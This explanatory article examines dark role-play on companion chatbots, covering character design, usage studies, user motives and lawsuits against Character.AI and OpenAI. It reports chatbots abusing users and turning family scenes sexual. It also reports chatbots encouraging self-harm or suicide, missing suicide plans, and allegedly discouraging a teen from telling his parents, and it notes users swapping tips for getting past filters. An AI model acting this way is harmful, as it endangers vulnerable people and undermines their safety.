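# Dark role-play with companion chatbots: harm to the user and the case for limits

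## What is dark role-play with a chatbot, and what does it mean to harm oneself by it?

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product that people use mainly for ongoing friendship, romance or play, rather than tasks such as writing code or looking up facts. The user types messages to a character, a personality that the chatbot keeps up throughout the chat, such as a vampire, a childhood friend, a therapist or a crime boss. Character.AI, one of the best-known such services, opened to the public in 2022 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Other services include Replika and Chai. On Character.AI and Chai, users write their own characters and share them with strangers.

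Much of what people do with companion chatbots is interactive fiction. The user writes what one person in the story says and does, and the chatbot writes the other part. In dark role-play, the scene contains violence, abuse, coercion or self-harm. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, use a wider label, "risky and dark roleplay", for any illicit or taboo scenario. They found such scenarios in about three in ten of the chat sessions that Character.AI users donated to them.

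Ruth, an invented example, is a forty-one-year-old bookkeeper who lives alone. Every night at about eleven she opens an app and spends an hour or two with Victor, a character that another user wrote. In the story she is Victor's wife. He mocks her, reads her letters and forbids her to leave the house. When she apologises, he finds something else wrong. Then she closes the app and goes to bed. Nobody else reads what she writes. She knows that Victor is software and, if asked, would say she enjoys the role-play.

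### How the chatbot plays its part

Whoever wrote Victor filled in a form. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes the one on Character.AI, which requires a name for the character and a greeting, the message that usually opens a new conversation. The creator may add a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters and a "definition" of up to 32,000, which holds the backstory and instructions on how the character talks and behaves. The character is public unless the creator changes the setting. Many of these texts put the user in a situation, such as being a captive or a celebrity's assistant, before the user types anything.

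The software then sends the text from the form to a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how such a model comes to play a part. The software places a preamble, which the user doesn't see, before the conversation. Like the opening of a play script, it introduces a dialogue, describes one of the speakers and gives a few sample lines. The user's message follows, and the model continues the script. The model supplies P(w<sub>n+1</sub> | w<sub>1</sub> … w<sub>n</sub>), the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given all the tokens so far. The software draws one token, adds it to the end and repeats until the reply is complete. When the user answers, the software feeds the lengthened text back into the model. For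 Ruth, w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>n</sub> include Victor's description, his greeting and whatever the two of them have written tonight. If the script so far contains a contemptuous husband, more contempt from him is a plausible continuation.

So there is nobody behind Victor who wants to hurt Ruth. Shanahan and colleagues describe the model's behavior as role-play "all the way down". They say the model draws on the stock figures of the novels and screenplays in its training text, with no true self underneath. Their paper deals mainly with models before the further training that companies use to make chatbots polite and safe. That training makes some continuations less likely, but a commercial chatbot still produces a character by continuing a script.

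The chatbot's part can also change. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the conversation gradually extends or overwrites the brief description at the start, and that the user can steer the character into a quite different role, deliberately or without noticing. They compare the chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. If Ruth grovels every night, the conversation fills with grovelling and contempt, and more of both becomes the natural continuation.

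The creator does not have firm control either. Kieserman and colleagues made forty copies of one character, each with the age 21 in just one of four boxes, and asked every copy how old it was. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one declined to answer, so all four boxes reach the model. They then made fifty more copies with contradictory ages in different boxes. No box consistently determined the answer, and the more contradictions they added, the more likely the character was to give an age that appeared in none of the boxes. This was a small test of a single fact, but it suggests that a line such as "Victor never threatens her" would act as one more piece of text to continue from rather than as a binding rule.

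A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, so the software has to leave something out of a long chat. *Prompt Guiding Explained*, Chaiverse's guide for people who build models for the Chai app, describes one way to do this. The character's persona always stays in the window, while the creator's sample dialogue drops out, oldest lines first, as the real conversation grows. Many systems also keep a stored memory. In *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026) describe a design in which the software saves past events as separate chunks of text and adds the ones relevant to the current exchange to the model's input. With such a memory, Victor can taunt Ruth on Thursday with something she let slip on Monday, whether or not she made it up. Wang and colleagues write that characters still tend to drift in long conversations.

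Filters are the remaining layer. Some act when a creator fills in the form. Kieserman and colleagues found that Character.AI blocked slurs and profanity by keyword, but not reliably. They reported a character described as a paedophile and found it still there several months later. Other filters act during the chat, on what the user types or what the model produces, and users complain of replies that stop mid-sentence. A company can also swap the model. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported that Character.AI had developed a separate model for teenagers to steer them away from sensitive or suggestive content, and that it would add a safety measure in some cases when it detected language about suicide or self-harm.

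To detect such language, a company can use a classifier, a program that assigns text to categories. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used an OpenAI classifier to check 17,305 exchanges between adults and role-play characters for harassment, hate, self-harm, sex and violence. Two of the researchers then checked what it had flagged. Categories like these sort text by subject, but they don't show who gets hurt in the story or whether the user means any of it.

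### Four situations that look alike on the screen

In a story about violence to others, the victims are fictional. The user may play the killer, the detective or a bystander. Kieserman and colleagues quote the description of a character who destroyed a whole village months before the scene opens, and they found that organised crime was a common setting. Such material is common in thrillers and war films, but here the user writes half of it.

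Ruth's story differs because the chatbot's character abuses hers. In the character descriptions that Kieserman and colleagues read, violence by the chatbot's character against the user's was more common than the reverse. They counted verbal abuse and humiliation as violence, along with blows. In one description, the character hates "you" for no stated reason, and the user has to find a way to make him fall in love. The descriptions show only what creators set up, and the researchers did not see what users did with them. But the word "you" matters, because an insult to Victor's wife reaches a real person, unlike an insult to a villager in a story. One person whom Deng and colleagues interviewed had gone to a harsh character to vent, received increasingly "toxic" messages, and said that the character stayed "in my head" afterwards. That is one person's recollection, and Ruth might report nothing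 similar.

In other stories, the user's character self-harms. The user writes the injury, and the chatbot writes the response of another character, who may plead, look away or approve. Researchers classify these stories differently. Kieserman and colleagues count physical harm to oneself as violence, along with shooting and slapping, while the classifier in Deng and colleagues' study has a separate category for self-harm. Neither scheme distinguishes a novelist whose plot needs the scene from a person who is rehearsing self-harm. How closely the story follows the user's own life is not enough to tell them apart either. A Reddit user in Kieserman and colleagues' study replayed situations that had once triggered episodes of mental illness, and described this as safe, controlled and an important part of recovery.

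Real distress voiced inside a story is different from all of these, because the user has stopped inventing. The user tells the character something true, either through the part or by dropping it for a line. Among the conversations that Zhang and colleagues classed as highly self-disclosing, 18 per cent involved suicidal thoughts. They classified the conversations with a language model that processed each session separately, and it may have misclassified some fiction as confession, though it is more dangerous to treat a real confession as fiction.

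Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this last situation in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. They had a language model simulate people in a suicidal crisis and hold twenty-turn conversations with chatbots on the market, including three Character.AI characters: a best friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader. Half of the simulated people were thinking about suicide without a specific plan (ideation), and the other half had chosen a means or a time (planning). A second model scored the replies. It found that the characters fully recognised the risk in 62 to 88 per cent of conversations about ideation, depending on the character, but in only 17 to 28 per cent of those about planning. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which withholds the top mark from any conversation in which the chatbot misses even one message about a plan. None of the simulated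 users was playing a role, and distress expressed through a fictional plot should be harder to spot.

A worried friend would want the chatbot to break character at such a moment, that is, to stop speaking as Victor and address Ruth as a real person. But it is hard to know when to do this. Suppose she types "I can't do this any more" on Tuesday as a line for Victor's wife, and again on Friday, after a terrible day at work, about herself. If nothing else in the chat differs, the model and the filter receive the same input. Ruth may not be sure herself which she meant. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) studies teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots. In accounts it draws on, role-play serves as a way to express difficult experiences, and some users had trouble telling memories of chats from memories of offline events.

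### Who counts as a vulnerable user

A vulnerable user is a person whose age, mental illness, distress or isolation makes harm from the role-play more likely or more severe. The definition deliberately includes both conditions that last for years and conditions that may pass in a week.

Researchers find it hard to separate standing vulnerabilities from acute warning signs. Liao and colleagues gave their simulated users two lists of attributes, one of nine standing vulnerabilities, such as a psychiatric diagnosis, failing health and social isolation, and one of ten acute warning signs, such as hopelessness, withdrawal and feeling trapped. But the first list also includes losing a job and the breakdown of a relationship, which are events rather than traits, and both lists include substance abuse and a sense of purposelessness.

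Deng and colleagues used questionnaires to measure depression, loneliness and social anxiety in 102 adults, then grouped them by their scores. Fifty-seven scored low on all three, and the other forty-five fell into three groups with raised scores on at least one measure. The researchers had excluded people with serious mental-health conditions or in psychiatric treatment, so these forty-five came from a sample already screened for good health. Depression scores also changed measurably in two of the three groups during the two-week study, so a person's place in a group was not fixed.

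A service could ask about lasting traits, such as age or a diagnosis, when someone signs up, but it can learn of a passing state only later, from how the person writes and behaves. When Ruth opened her account, she had nothing to declare except that she lived alone. If her mother dies in March, Ruth is a vulnerable user for some weeks, and no form she has filled in will show it. A label based only on lasting traits would miss her then, and it would permanently mark a man who had a severe depression ten years ago and has been well since. The label can't rely only on passing states either, because a thirteen-year-old is vulnerable even when in a good mood.

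Being vulnerable in this sense means being at risk, and a vulnerable person may still be able to make up their own mind. Even in mourning, Ruth may know perfectly well how she wants to spend her evenings.

### Harm to oneself, and who may limit it

Victor's wife suffers every night, but that may not harm Ruth. The play harms Ruth only if it affects her own life: her sleep, her mood, her idea of how others may treat her or, at worst, her safety. She would then be harming herself in the sense that she opens the app each night knowing what is in it.

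That description fits only while the scene remains the one she chose, and the chatbot writes half of the text. One person interviewed by Deng and colleagues said that characters became sexual "when I was not looking for that". A user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* had set up a character as a parent, and the chatbot kept turning the relationship sexual. It would be odd to say that this user chose that result by starting the chat. In the Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues read, users disagree about whether the company, the character's creator or the person typing is to blame for such changes.

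In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill distinguished conduct that affects only the person who chooses it, or affects others only with their free consent, from conduct that affects others without their consent. Later writers call these self-regarding and other-regarding conduct. Mill held that society may use compulsion to prevent harm to others, but that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel them.

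Ruth's evening role-play seems about as self-regarding as conduct can be, since she is an adult, she plays alone, and Victor's cruelty can hurt only her. If it does hurt her, who may set limits: Ruth alone, the company that runs the model, the stranger who wrote Victor, or the state?

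## How common is it, and what do users want from it?

Estimates of how common dark role-play is depend on what researchers count. Zhang and colleagues' figure of three in ten was a share of donated chat sessions. Other teams have counted the characters that people write for one another, or the days on which children typed something violent to a chatbot. None of these counts gives the share of adults who, like Ruth, go back every night to a chatbot character that abuses the character they play.

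### Violent characters on Character.AI

Between April and August 2025, Kieserman and colleagues collected the descriptions that define 5,761,412 characters on Character.AI. They analysed two English-language samples: the 1,468 most popular characters, measured by likes and messages exchanged, and 1,000 chosen at random. The median popular character had almost 29 million exchanges with users, and the median random one had about 800. The researchers labelled each description by the kind of relationship and setting its creator had laid out, and a description could have several labels.

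| What the description sets up | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power between character and user | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Obsessive or controlling attachment | 18% | 9% |
| A dangerous or inescapable situation | 10% | 10% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |

The researchers counted characters as violent for physical attacks and verbal abuse, but also if the creator called them ruthless or wrote that they would kill to protect the user. A character's job alone could also qualify. Since 8 per cent of the popular characters belong to the mafia or a similar group, a fair share of the 22 per cent counted as violent may be gangsters who flirt with the user rather than hurt anyone. The researchers also found that the wording was not especially graphic.

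The gap between 22 and 12 per cent may reflect differences in how fully characters are described as well as a preference for violent ones. Many people do open these stories and keep typing, but popular characters also tend to have fuller descriptions (their creators specified a gender in 88 per cent of cases, against 76 per cent for the random sample), and violence is harder to find in a description with little detail. Sparse descriptions are normal on the site; Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, found that only a third of the characters they collected had a long description and 4 per cent had a definition.

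In the descriptions that Kieserman and colleagues read, the stronger party was usually the chatbot's character, such as a boss, prince, celebrity or captor. Lee and Joseph found a similar pattern in the greetings of 2.1 million characters, gathered between July 2024 and January 2025. They used a computer to compare the words that describe the user with those that describe everyone else in the scene. The greetings often made the user less powerful and more feminine than the others, so a character like Victor is not unusual on Character.AI.

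A character's description and greeting set up the role-play, but the user can take it in a different direction. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, mention a fifteen-year-old whose favourite character was Alice the Bully, which had more than 316 million chats. The teenager had discovered Alice through a YouTube video about "putting Alice the Bully in her place", in which Alice is the one being bullied. A coder working from her description and greeting would presumably mark her as abusive to the user.

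A chatbot with a harmless description can also end up in a violent chat, because the user can introduce the violence. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) examines conversations that users had shared on Reddit and reports that chatbots played along with users' harmful messages in 45 to 70 per cent of cases and rarely refused. People tend to post the chats that struck them, so the rate in ordinary use could well be different.

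### What children type

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) examined role-play more directly, using data from Aura, a company that sells parents an app for monitoring their children's phones and tablets. The app includes an optional on-screen keyboard that records what the child types. Between January and September 2025, it recorded the messages that 3,363 young people sent to 88 chatbot apps, including ChatGPT and Character.AI.

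The researchers analysed 42,355 user-app-days, each consisting of everything one person typed into one app on one day. A language model sorted these into themes, and two people labelled 360 of them by hand to check its accuracy. The model's average score across the themes was 0.81, where 1 means no missed or false labels. A day counted as violent if even one message described, threatened or inflicted violence, such as a single slap in a long romance.

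By that standard, 15 per cent of the user-app-days were violent. They came from 702 users, 21 per cent of the sample, who averaged about nine violent days each. The typical young person in the study used chatbot apps on only four days, so frequent users account for much of the 15 per cent. Violence and sexual role-play often occurred on the same day in the same app, and the researchers saw many messages that combined the two.

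Violence appeared more often among younger users. It occurred on 15 to 24 per cent of days among those under twelve, depending on age, and on 6 to 8 per cent among sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds. Part of the gap may come from the older group's use of chatbots as a tool, often for schoolwork, on 80 per cent of their days. This use can add days without violence to the total, which lowers the violent share even if role-play continues as before. Maheux and colleagues raise other doubts. Parents of a young child may buy a monitoring app because the child already worries them, while older teenagers can avoid monitoring by borrowing a friend's phone. Some of the recorded ages are also clearly wrong, since eight users were listed as one year old.

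Users also typed the most on days when their chats were violent, and the researchers treat the amount of typing as a rough measure of engagement. But it doesn't seem to measure the appeal of violence itself. Role-play requires the user to write half a story, whereas a homework question takes one line, and sexual and romantic role-play had the next highest word counts.

Maheux and colleagues suspect that their figures are too low, because children can switch the keyboard off before a conversation they want to hide from their parents. They may be right, though the worried parents in the sample could make the figures too high. A bigger limitation is that the keyboard records only the child's half of the chat, so a child who writes about blocking a punch may be responding to a fight that the chatbot started.

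The researchers also did not measure how any of these children were doing, before or afterwards. An afternoon of cartoon swordfights and an evening when a frightened child replays a beating each count as one violent day. If the 15 per cent doubled next year, we could not tell from that alone whether more children had come to harm.

### Why the company's own figures were higher

Seven months before the study came out, Aura (2025) published far more alarming numbers. It reported that about 37 per cent of interactions involved violence, and that the figure was 44 per cent among eleven-year-olds. The data were apparently the same, since Aura also described more than 3,000 children and 42,000 days of activity.

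The difference lies in the denominator. Aura's 37 per cent is a share of the occasions on which children used AI for companionship, and these made up 42 per cent of all their AI use. Multiplying the two gives

0.42 × 0.37 ≈ 0.155,

or about 15 per cent of all use, which is what Maheux and colleagues found. Out of a hundred days of chatbot use, roughly 42 involved companionship and 15 or 16 involved violence.

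Both figures are correct. The 15 per cent shows how much of children's chatbot use is violent. For companion chatbots in particular, the 37 per cent is arguably more useful, because it leaves out days when children used chatbots only for homework. But it is easy to misread. Harrison Dupré's *The Things Young Kids Are Using AI for Are Absolutely Horrifying*, a 2025 article for Futurism, presented both the 42 and the 37 per cent as shares of children rather than of use. Axios' *AI companions* (2025) attributed the figures to children's survey answers, although they came from the children's devices.

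Aura has a commercial interest in these findings. Aura (2025) announced in a press release that violence "is sweeping kids' digital worlds", and when the journal article appeared, Aura (2026) advised parents to get "tools like Aura". In that second release, the company also said that 62 per cent of kids use AI as a tool, but that figure is the share of days, and the share of users is 83 per cent. Six of the nine researchers on the study work for Aura, and two of them own shares in it. This doesn't make the count wrong, and the lead researcher is at the University of North Carolina, but it is a reason to take the numbers from the journal article, where the denominators are clear.

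### What users say they get from it

To learn why young people play this way, Blake and colleagues spent eight months on Character.AI's official server on Discord, a chat platform. The server has more than 500,000 members, who discuss the service there. The researchers analysed introductions posted by 4,172 members. Half of these members gave an age between 13 and 17, and about a third gave no age. The study took place before Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025.

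The large number describes only who was on the fan server. The study's claims about motives rest on 148 posts by users under 18 who were keen enough to join the server and write about their characters. Anyone who had tried an abusive character, hated it and deleted the app would be missing from this sample.

The researchers identified three motives in these posts. Restoration is the search for relief or comfort, which a dark character can provide. One user said that "angst bots help me get out my anger". Exploration means making things up and testing limits, including with kidnappings and shoot-outs. Transformation means working on something from one's own life or trying out an identity. A fourteen-year-old built a trio of "fake friends" who leave the user out, and another preferred family characters "because I have family issues".

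Blake and colleagues also sorted the characters into seven types. One type, the "Dark Soul", is a brooding, damaged or cruel figure meant for emotionally heavy stories. Their example is a gloomy neighbour. One user might complain to him after a bad day, another might write a tragedy around him, and a third might try to cheer him up and learn something from the attempt. So even a complete list of the characters someone talks to would not show why they talk to them.

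Control is a recurring theme. One minor posted a screenshot of a character being struck by lightning over and over at the user's command. Blake and colleagues compare this to the way players torment their characters in The Sims, a life-simulation game. Users who play the weaker character can still control the scene. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,374 Reddit discussions and concluded that Character.AI users are both performers and directors. Ruth may play Victor's cowering wife while deciding what the scene is about and when it ends.

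Some users seem to be rehearsing. Blake and colleagues read the sparring with Alice the Bully as practice in standing up for oneself, which is plausible, but they could not find out whether anyone then stood up to a real bully. Others say they are working through their own experiences, including the Reddit user who replayed situations that had once triggered episodes of mental illness and a teenager on the Discord server who wrote of projecting onto characters with mental-health problems. These are sincere reports of what felt useful, but finding out whether such users' symptoms improve would take measurements over time.

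Much dark role-play is just entertainment. One teenager planned to talk to an "angst bot" and cry at two in the morning out of boredom. An older user said that a long childhood role-play in which characters were tortured was only for fun and "meant nothing". On Reddit, Kieserman and colleagues found people who used characters to get past writer's block, and one who liked not knowing what the chatbot would write next. They point out that romance novels are full of captors and dangerous men. A reader who enjoys those novels may want a chatbot to play a mafia husband simply because they like that kind of story.

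Blake and colleagues warn that adults mistake such play for distress. They argue that earlier research on harmful chatbot behaviour probably included some teenagers who were trolling the chatbot, and they cite a case in which classifiers from the AI company Anthropic flagged games of Dungeons & Dragons as harmful. They want companies to moderate by what the user is trying to do rather than by topic. The warning is fair, because the post about crying at two in the morning would alarm almost anyone who read it without context.

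But this evidence could just as easily lead us to underestimate how many users are in difficulty. Among the thirteen- to seventeen-year-olds, 15 per cent mentioned a mental-health concern when they introduced themselves. Blake and colleagues acknowledge that users may have shared the funny stories and kept quiet about serious trouble. They did not interview anyone or see the chats, and a person in difficulty might also say "it was only for fun". The posts show that some dark play is playful cruelty or deliberate sadness, but we can't use them to estimate how much.

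### Too much, and too little

Many users want darker role-play than the chatbots allow. On the Discord server, they complained about villains who "suddenly have morals" and refuse to kill anyone. A thirteen-year-old who liked mafia boss characters wanted to be able to punch them before a warning appeared. Filters blocked fantasy scenes, such as a dragon attacking a village, that the same teenagers could watch in a cartoon. One teenager wanted gore as an escape from reality, and another only wanted to describe scars and wounds.

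The Reddit users in Kieserman and colleagues' study had similar complaints about sex and romance. Far more objected to too little sexual content than to too much, though the researchers wanted to capture the range of experiences and did not publish a tally. One user said the filter now blocked cuddling and kissing. Another pointed out that characters could still demean people for their gender or a disability. Some traded tips for getting past the filter.

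Other users got sexual content they had not asked for. One posted on Reddit a chatbot's description of sexual coercion, with a warning for anyone who, like the poster, found such material triggering. On the Discord server, teenagers described parent and sibling characters who made sexual advances in stories meant to be about family.

A woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) had a companion who sounds much like Victor. He was based on a character with a mental illness from a book she didn't know, and at first he seemed like a gentleman. Later he told her that she looked like an idiot and objected to the dress she planned to wear to a party. When she wanted to end the relationship, he brought up self-harm and suicide. She said the experience was triggering and that she was afraid to try another such relationship. Unlike Ruth, who knows what Victor is like when she opens the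 app, this woman found out what her companion was like after she had become attached.

The same person could make both sets of complaints. Someone may want the mafia boss to fight properly and still be upset when he turns the scene sexual. In each case the user has lost control of the story, either to a filter or to the character. A stricter or looser setting for the whole service would address one complaint but make the other worse.

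A few people, however, got what they wanted and were unhappy. Kieserman and colleagues read 830 posts about what users called addiction to Character.AI. One user said that the characters "literally treated me like i've always wanted to be in my fantasies". Another had been averaging almost seven hours a day, hoping to cure their loneliness, and felt lonelier. Some users were grateful for the escape, including one who credited the app with drawing them away from more harmful addictions. The researchers did not separate dark stories from gentle ones, so the complaints may have less to do with cruelty than with characters always being available.

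## What do the lawsuits allege, and what have courts decided?

The lawsuits concern users, most of them teenagers, whose families believe a chatbot helped drive them to self-harm or suicide. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her son, and families in Texas, Colorado and New York followed. Kentucky's attorney general sued in January 2026. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held any chatbot company liable for a user's suicide or self-harm. Garcia and the families in four other cases settled before trial, so most of what the public knows comes from complaints, which contain the plaintiffs' untested accusations.

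Some of these cases involve the death of a child. In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour, and many other countries have similar crisis lines.

### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III was fourteen when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) gives a detailed account of what followed. In that order, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of his mother's case go ahead. Conway took the account from Garcia's complaint. A judge at that stage has to treat the plaintiff's factual allegations as true to decide whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so her account is not a finding that any of it happened.

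Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. He played under invented names, including Daenero. The scenes Conway quotes are affectionate, romantic and sometimes sexual, and none is violent. In one, he told Daenerys that his world was cruel and that he was meaningless in it, but that he would keep living and try to get back to her. The character asked him to stay faithful. In their last exchange, on 28 February 2024, he wrote about coming home to her, and the character urged him to come. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

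In a love story about a distant queen, "coming home" is an ordinary line. Anyone who knows how Sewell died will read it as a statement about death, but the model had only the text. Ruth's "I can't do this any more" is ambiguous in the same way. The whole conversation gave more reason to worry than its last lines did. Sewell had already told the character that he felt meaningless, and Garcia alleged that characters had made remarks about suicide in earlier chats.

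According to the complaint, Sewell became withdrawn within a couple of months of downloading the app, quit his school's junior basketball team and did worse in class. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media. Sewell wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without Daenerys. Five days before he died, his parents confiscated his phone because of his mental health and behaviour.

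Garcia's lawyers argue that the app caused this decline, but no jury heard the evidence. The boy may have been becoming ill anyway and gone to the characters for relief, or both may be true, with each making the other worse.

### The Texas and Colorado families

In December 2024, two Texas families filed a federal lawsuit that did not involve a death. One of the children was a seventeen-year-old boy with autism who had been arguing with his parents about screen time. The families alleged that one character spoke approvingly to him of self-harm, and that another, when he complained about his parents' limits, expressed sympathy with children who kill their parents. They said he withdrew from his family, harmed himself and became violent at home. The other child, an eleven-year-old girl, had allegedly received sexual content from the app since she was nine.

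The boy's case is closer to dark role-play than Sewell's, because the alleged messages are about violence and self-harm. But he was complaining about his actual parents, so if the families' account is right, the character answered a real grievance as if it were part of a violent story. The history of conflict at home makes it harder to tell how much the messages affected him. It may have made him easier to sway, but he may also have become violent without the messages.

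In September 2025 the parents of Juliana Peralta, a thirteen-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023, filed a suit known by her mother's surname, Montoya. Juliana had confided in a character based on a video-game hero. Her parents alleged that she repeatedly told it she was suicidal, that the app never directed her to crisis help or alerted an adult, and that other characters drew her into sexual conversations. They said she had mild anxiety but was doing well until she grew distant in her last months.

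According to published accounts, the hero replied to her kindly, telling her not to think that way and that they would get through it together. Her parents object that in those conversations the chatbot stayed in character and offered a friend's encouragement when she needed a real adult. A filter for cruelty would not have flagged such replies. The failure, if there was one, resembles the missed warnings in Liao and colleagues' simulated crises.

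According to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), families in other cases accused the service of giving children sexual content or encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence. A company could prevent one of these kinds of conversation without preventing the others.

### Kentucky's quoted chats

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, first filed the state's complaint with many passages blacked out, then filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026. In a Reuters report on the new filing, Horwitz (2026) describes several examples that the state dates to 2025. In one, a chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and recommended a dangerous way of losing weight. In another, a chatbot encouraged someone who said they were considering self-harm. The state also cites a March 2025 email to Character.AI's help centre,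 in which a user reported that a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked the user for being mentally ill and urged them towards suicide.

Horwitz cautions that it is unclear how these chats came about. The filing does not give every user's age, although the state alleges that at least some were children. Without the earlier messages, a reader cannot know whether the user was confiding in the chatbot, role-playing or testing what it would produce. A user might have chosen a bully character and asked for insults, as some teenagers do with Alice. But it is hard to think of a story that would make specific encouragement to self-harm acceptable in a reply to a child.

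Unlike the bare transcripts, the help-centre email shows the user complaining to the company, which suggests that the aggression was unwelcome. If the email is authentic, it is evidence that Character.AI had been told about this kind of reply. It doesn't show how often such replies occurred.

Coleman's case also differs from the families' in what he has to prove. States usually bring such cases under consumer-protection law. They can often win by showing that a company sold a dangerous product or misled the public about it, and they need not prove that the product caused a particular death. Character.AI says it prioritises its users' safety. A spokesman for Google, which licensed Character.AI's technology in 2024, told Reuters that Google had no role in developing Character.AI's products.

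### A general assistant instead of a character

Matthew and Maria Raine's suit against OpenAI is often mentioned alongside these cases, though it concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, rather than a companion chatbot. Their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, had been talking to ChatGPT before he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in a California state court that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, given him harmful information and discouraged him from telling them. OpenAI denies that its products were responsible for his death (Fortune, 2026).

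Fiction comes into the dispute at one point, where the two sides disagree about whether presenting a request as part of a story led the chatbot to give answers it should have refused, and about who is to blame. A user who makes such a request wants information, whereas Ruth wants the scene itself. A company could respond to such requests by refusing to give certain facts in any setting, fictional or not, but this would not change Victor's contempt for his wife.

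The Raines' case is ongoing. It and similar suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 23-year-old graduate student that Fortune also mentions, show that this kind of accusation can arise even when the chatbot has no persona and the user is an adult. The suits provide little evidence about whether dark role-play is harmful.

### What the Garcia order decided

Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google asked the court to dismiss the Florida suit. In May 2025 Conway mostly refused. She let Garcia pursue claims for negligence, wrongful death, failure to warn, product liability, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment, the last of which concerned subscription fees and Sewell's data. She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component and for aiding Character.AI. Conway did not decide whether a Florida court had jurisdiction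 over the founders personally.

Conway dismissed only one claim outright, that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She reasoned that under Florida law the conduct usually has to include offensive physical contact. It must also be aimed at the person suing or, if aimed at her child, happen in her presence, and Garcia had known nothing about the chats. Futurism attributed the dismissal to the difficulty of proving such distress in someone who has died, but Conway did not give that reason.

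The product claims matter most for role-play. Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product can be liable for injuries the product causes even if nobody proves the company was careless. But American courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. Conway cites suits over a video game that a mother blamed for her son's stabbing, over *Dungeons & Dragons*, and over games and films said to have led a boy to kill. In each, the court declined to apply strict liability to the content. By contrast, a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product, because the person suing said that the app's design had distracted a driver.

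Garcia's complaint objected both to what the characters wrote about sex and suicide and to how the app worked. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stammering and pausing to type. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that the app was a product for the purposes of her claims about defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it.

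If Ruth came to harm and sued, the idea of a contemptuous husband would not count as a defective product under this approach, any more than a novel about one would. She might still claim that the app lacked a button for reporting Victor when he started behaving in ways she had never wanted.

The sentences in between are harder to classify. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but everything a character writes depends on the software's design. Unlike a book's printer, a chatbot company influences the plot, because it trains the model that composes the dialogue. A plaintiff could therefore describe Victor's steadily increasing cruelty as a defect in the model, while the company could describe it as part of the story. A later court may have to choose between those descriptions. Conway did not, because age checks and reporting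 tools are fairly clearly matters of design.

### Is a character's dialogue speech?

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, barred the whole suit. Software has no free speech rights, so they argued that users had a right to receive what the characters wrote. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. She compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of her young male customers.

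Conway was not persuaded that there was any speech for the users to receive. The defendants had compared chatbot characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects because games communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot. Conway answered that the defendants had not explained how a language model's output resembled a game in the respects that matter. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI system. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", so the company could argue the point again later with more evidence.

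Free-speech advocates criticized the ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the civil-liberties group FIRE, calls the analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, also argues that Conway got it wrong.

Their case seems stronger for role-play than for most other uses of a chatbot. A scene between Ruth and Victor has characters, dialogue and a plot. One person writes half of it, and another wrote Victor's backstory, so a company or court that cuts the scene short interrupts something two people helped to make. But no person chose the sentence in which Victor threatens her, and whether that sentence is protected speech remains uncertain. Even if it were, a company would not necessarily have a constitutional right to leave out a reporting button.

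No higher court took up the question in Garcia's case. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a suit, as FIRE notes, and the case settled before final judgment. Conway's order does not bind other judges, although lawyers can cite it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope about how the litigation will end.

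### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

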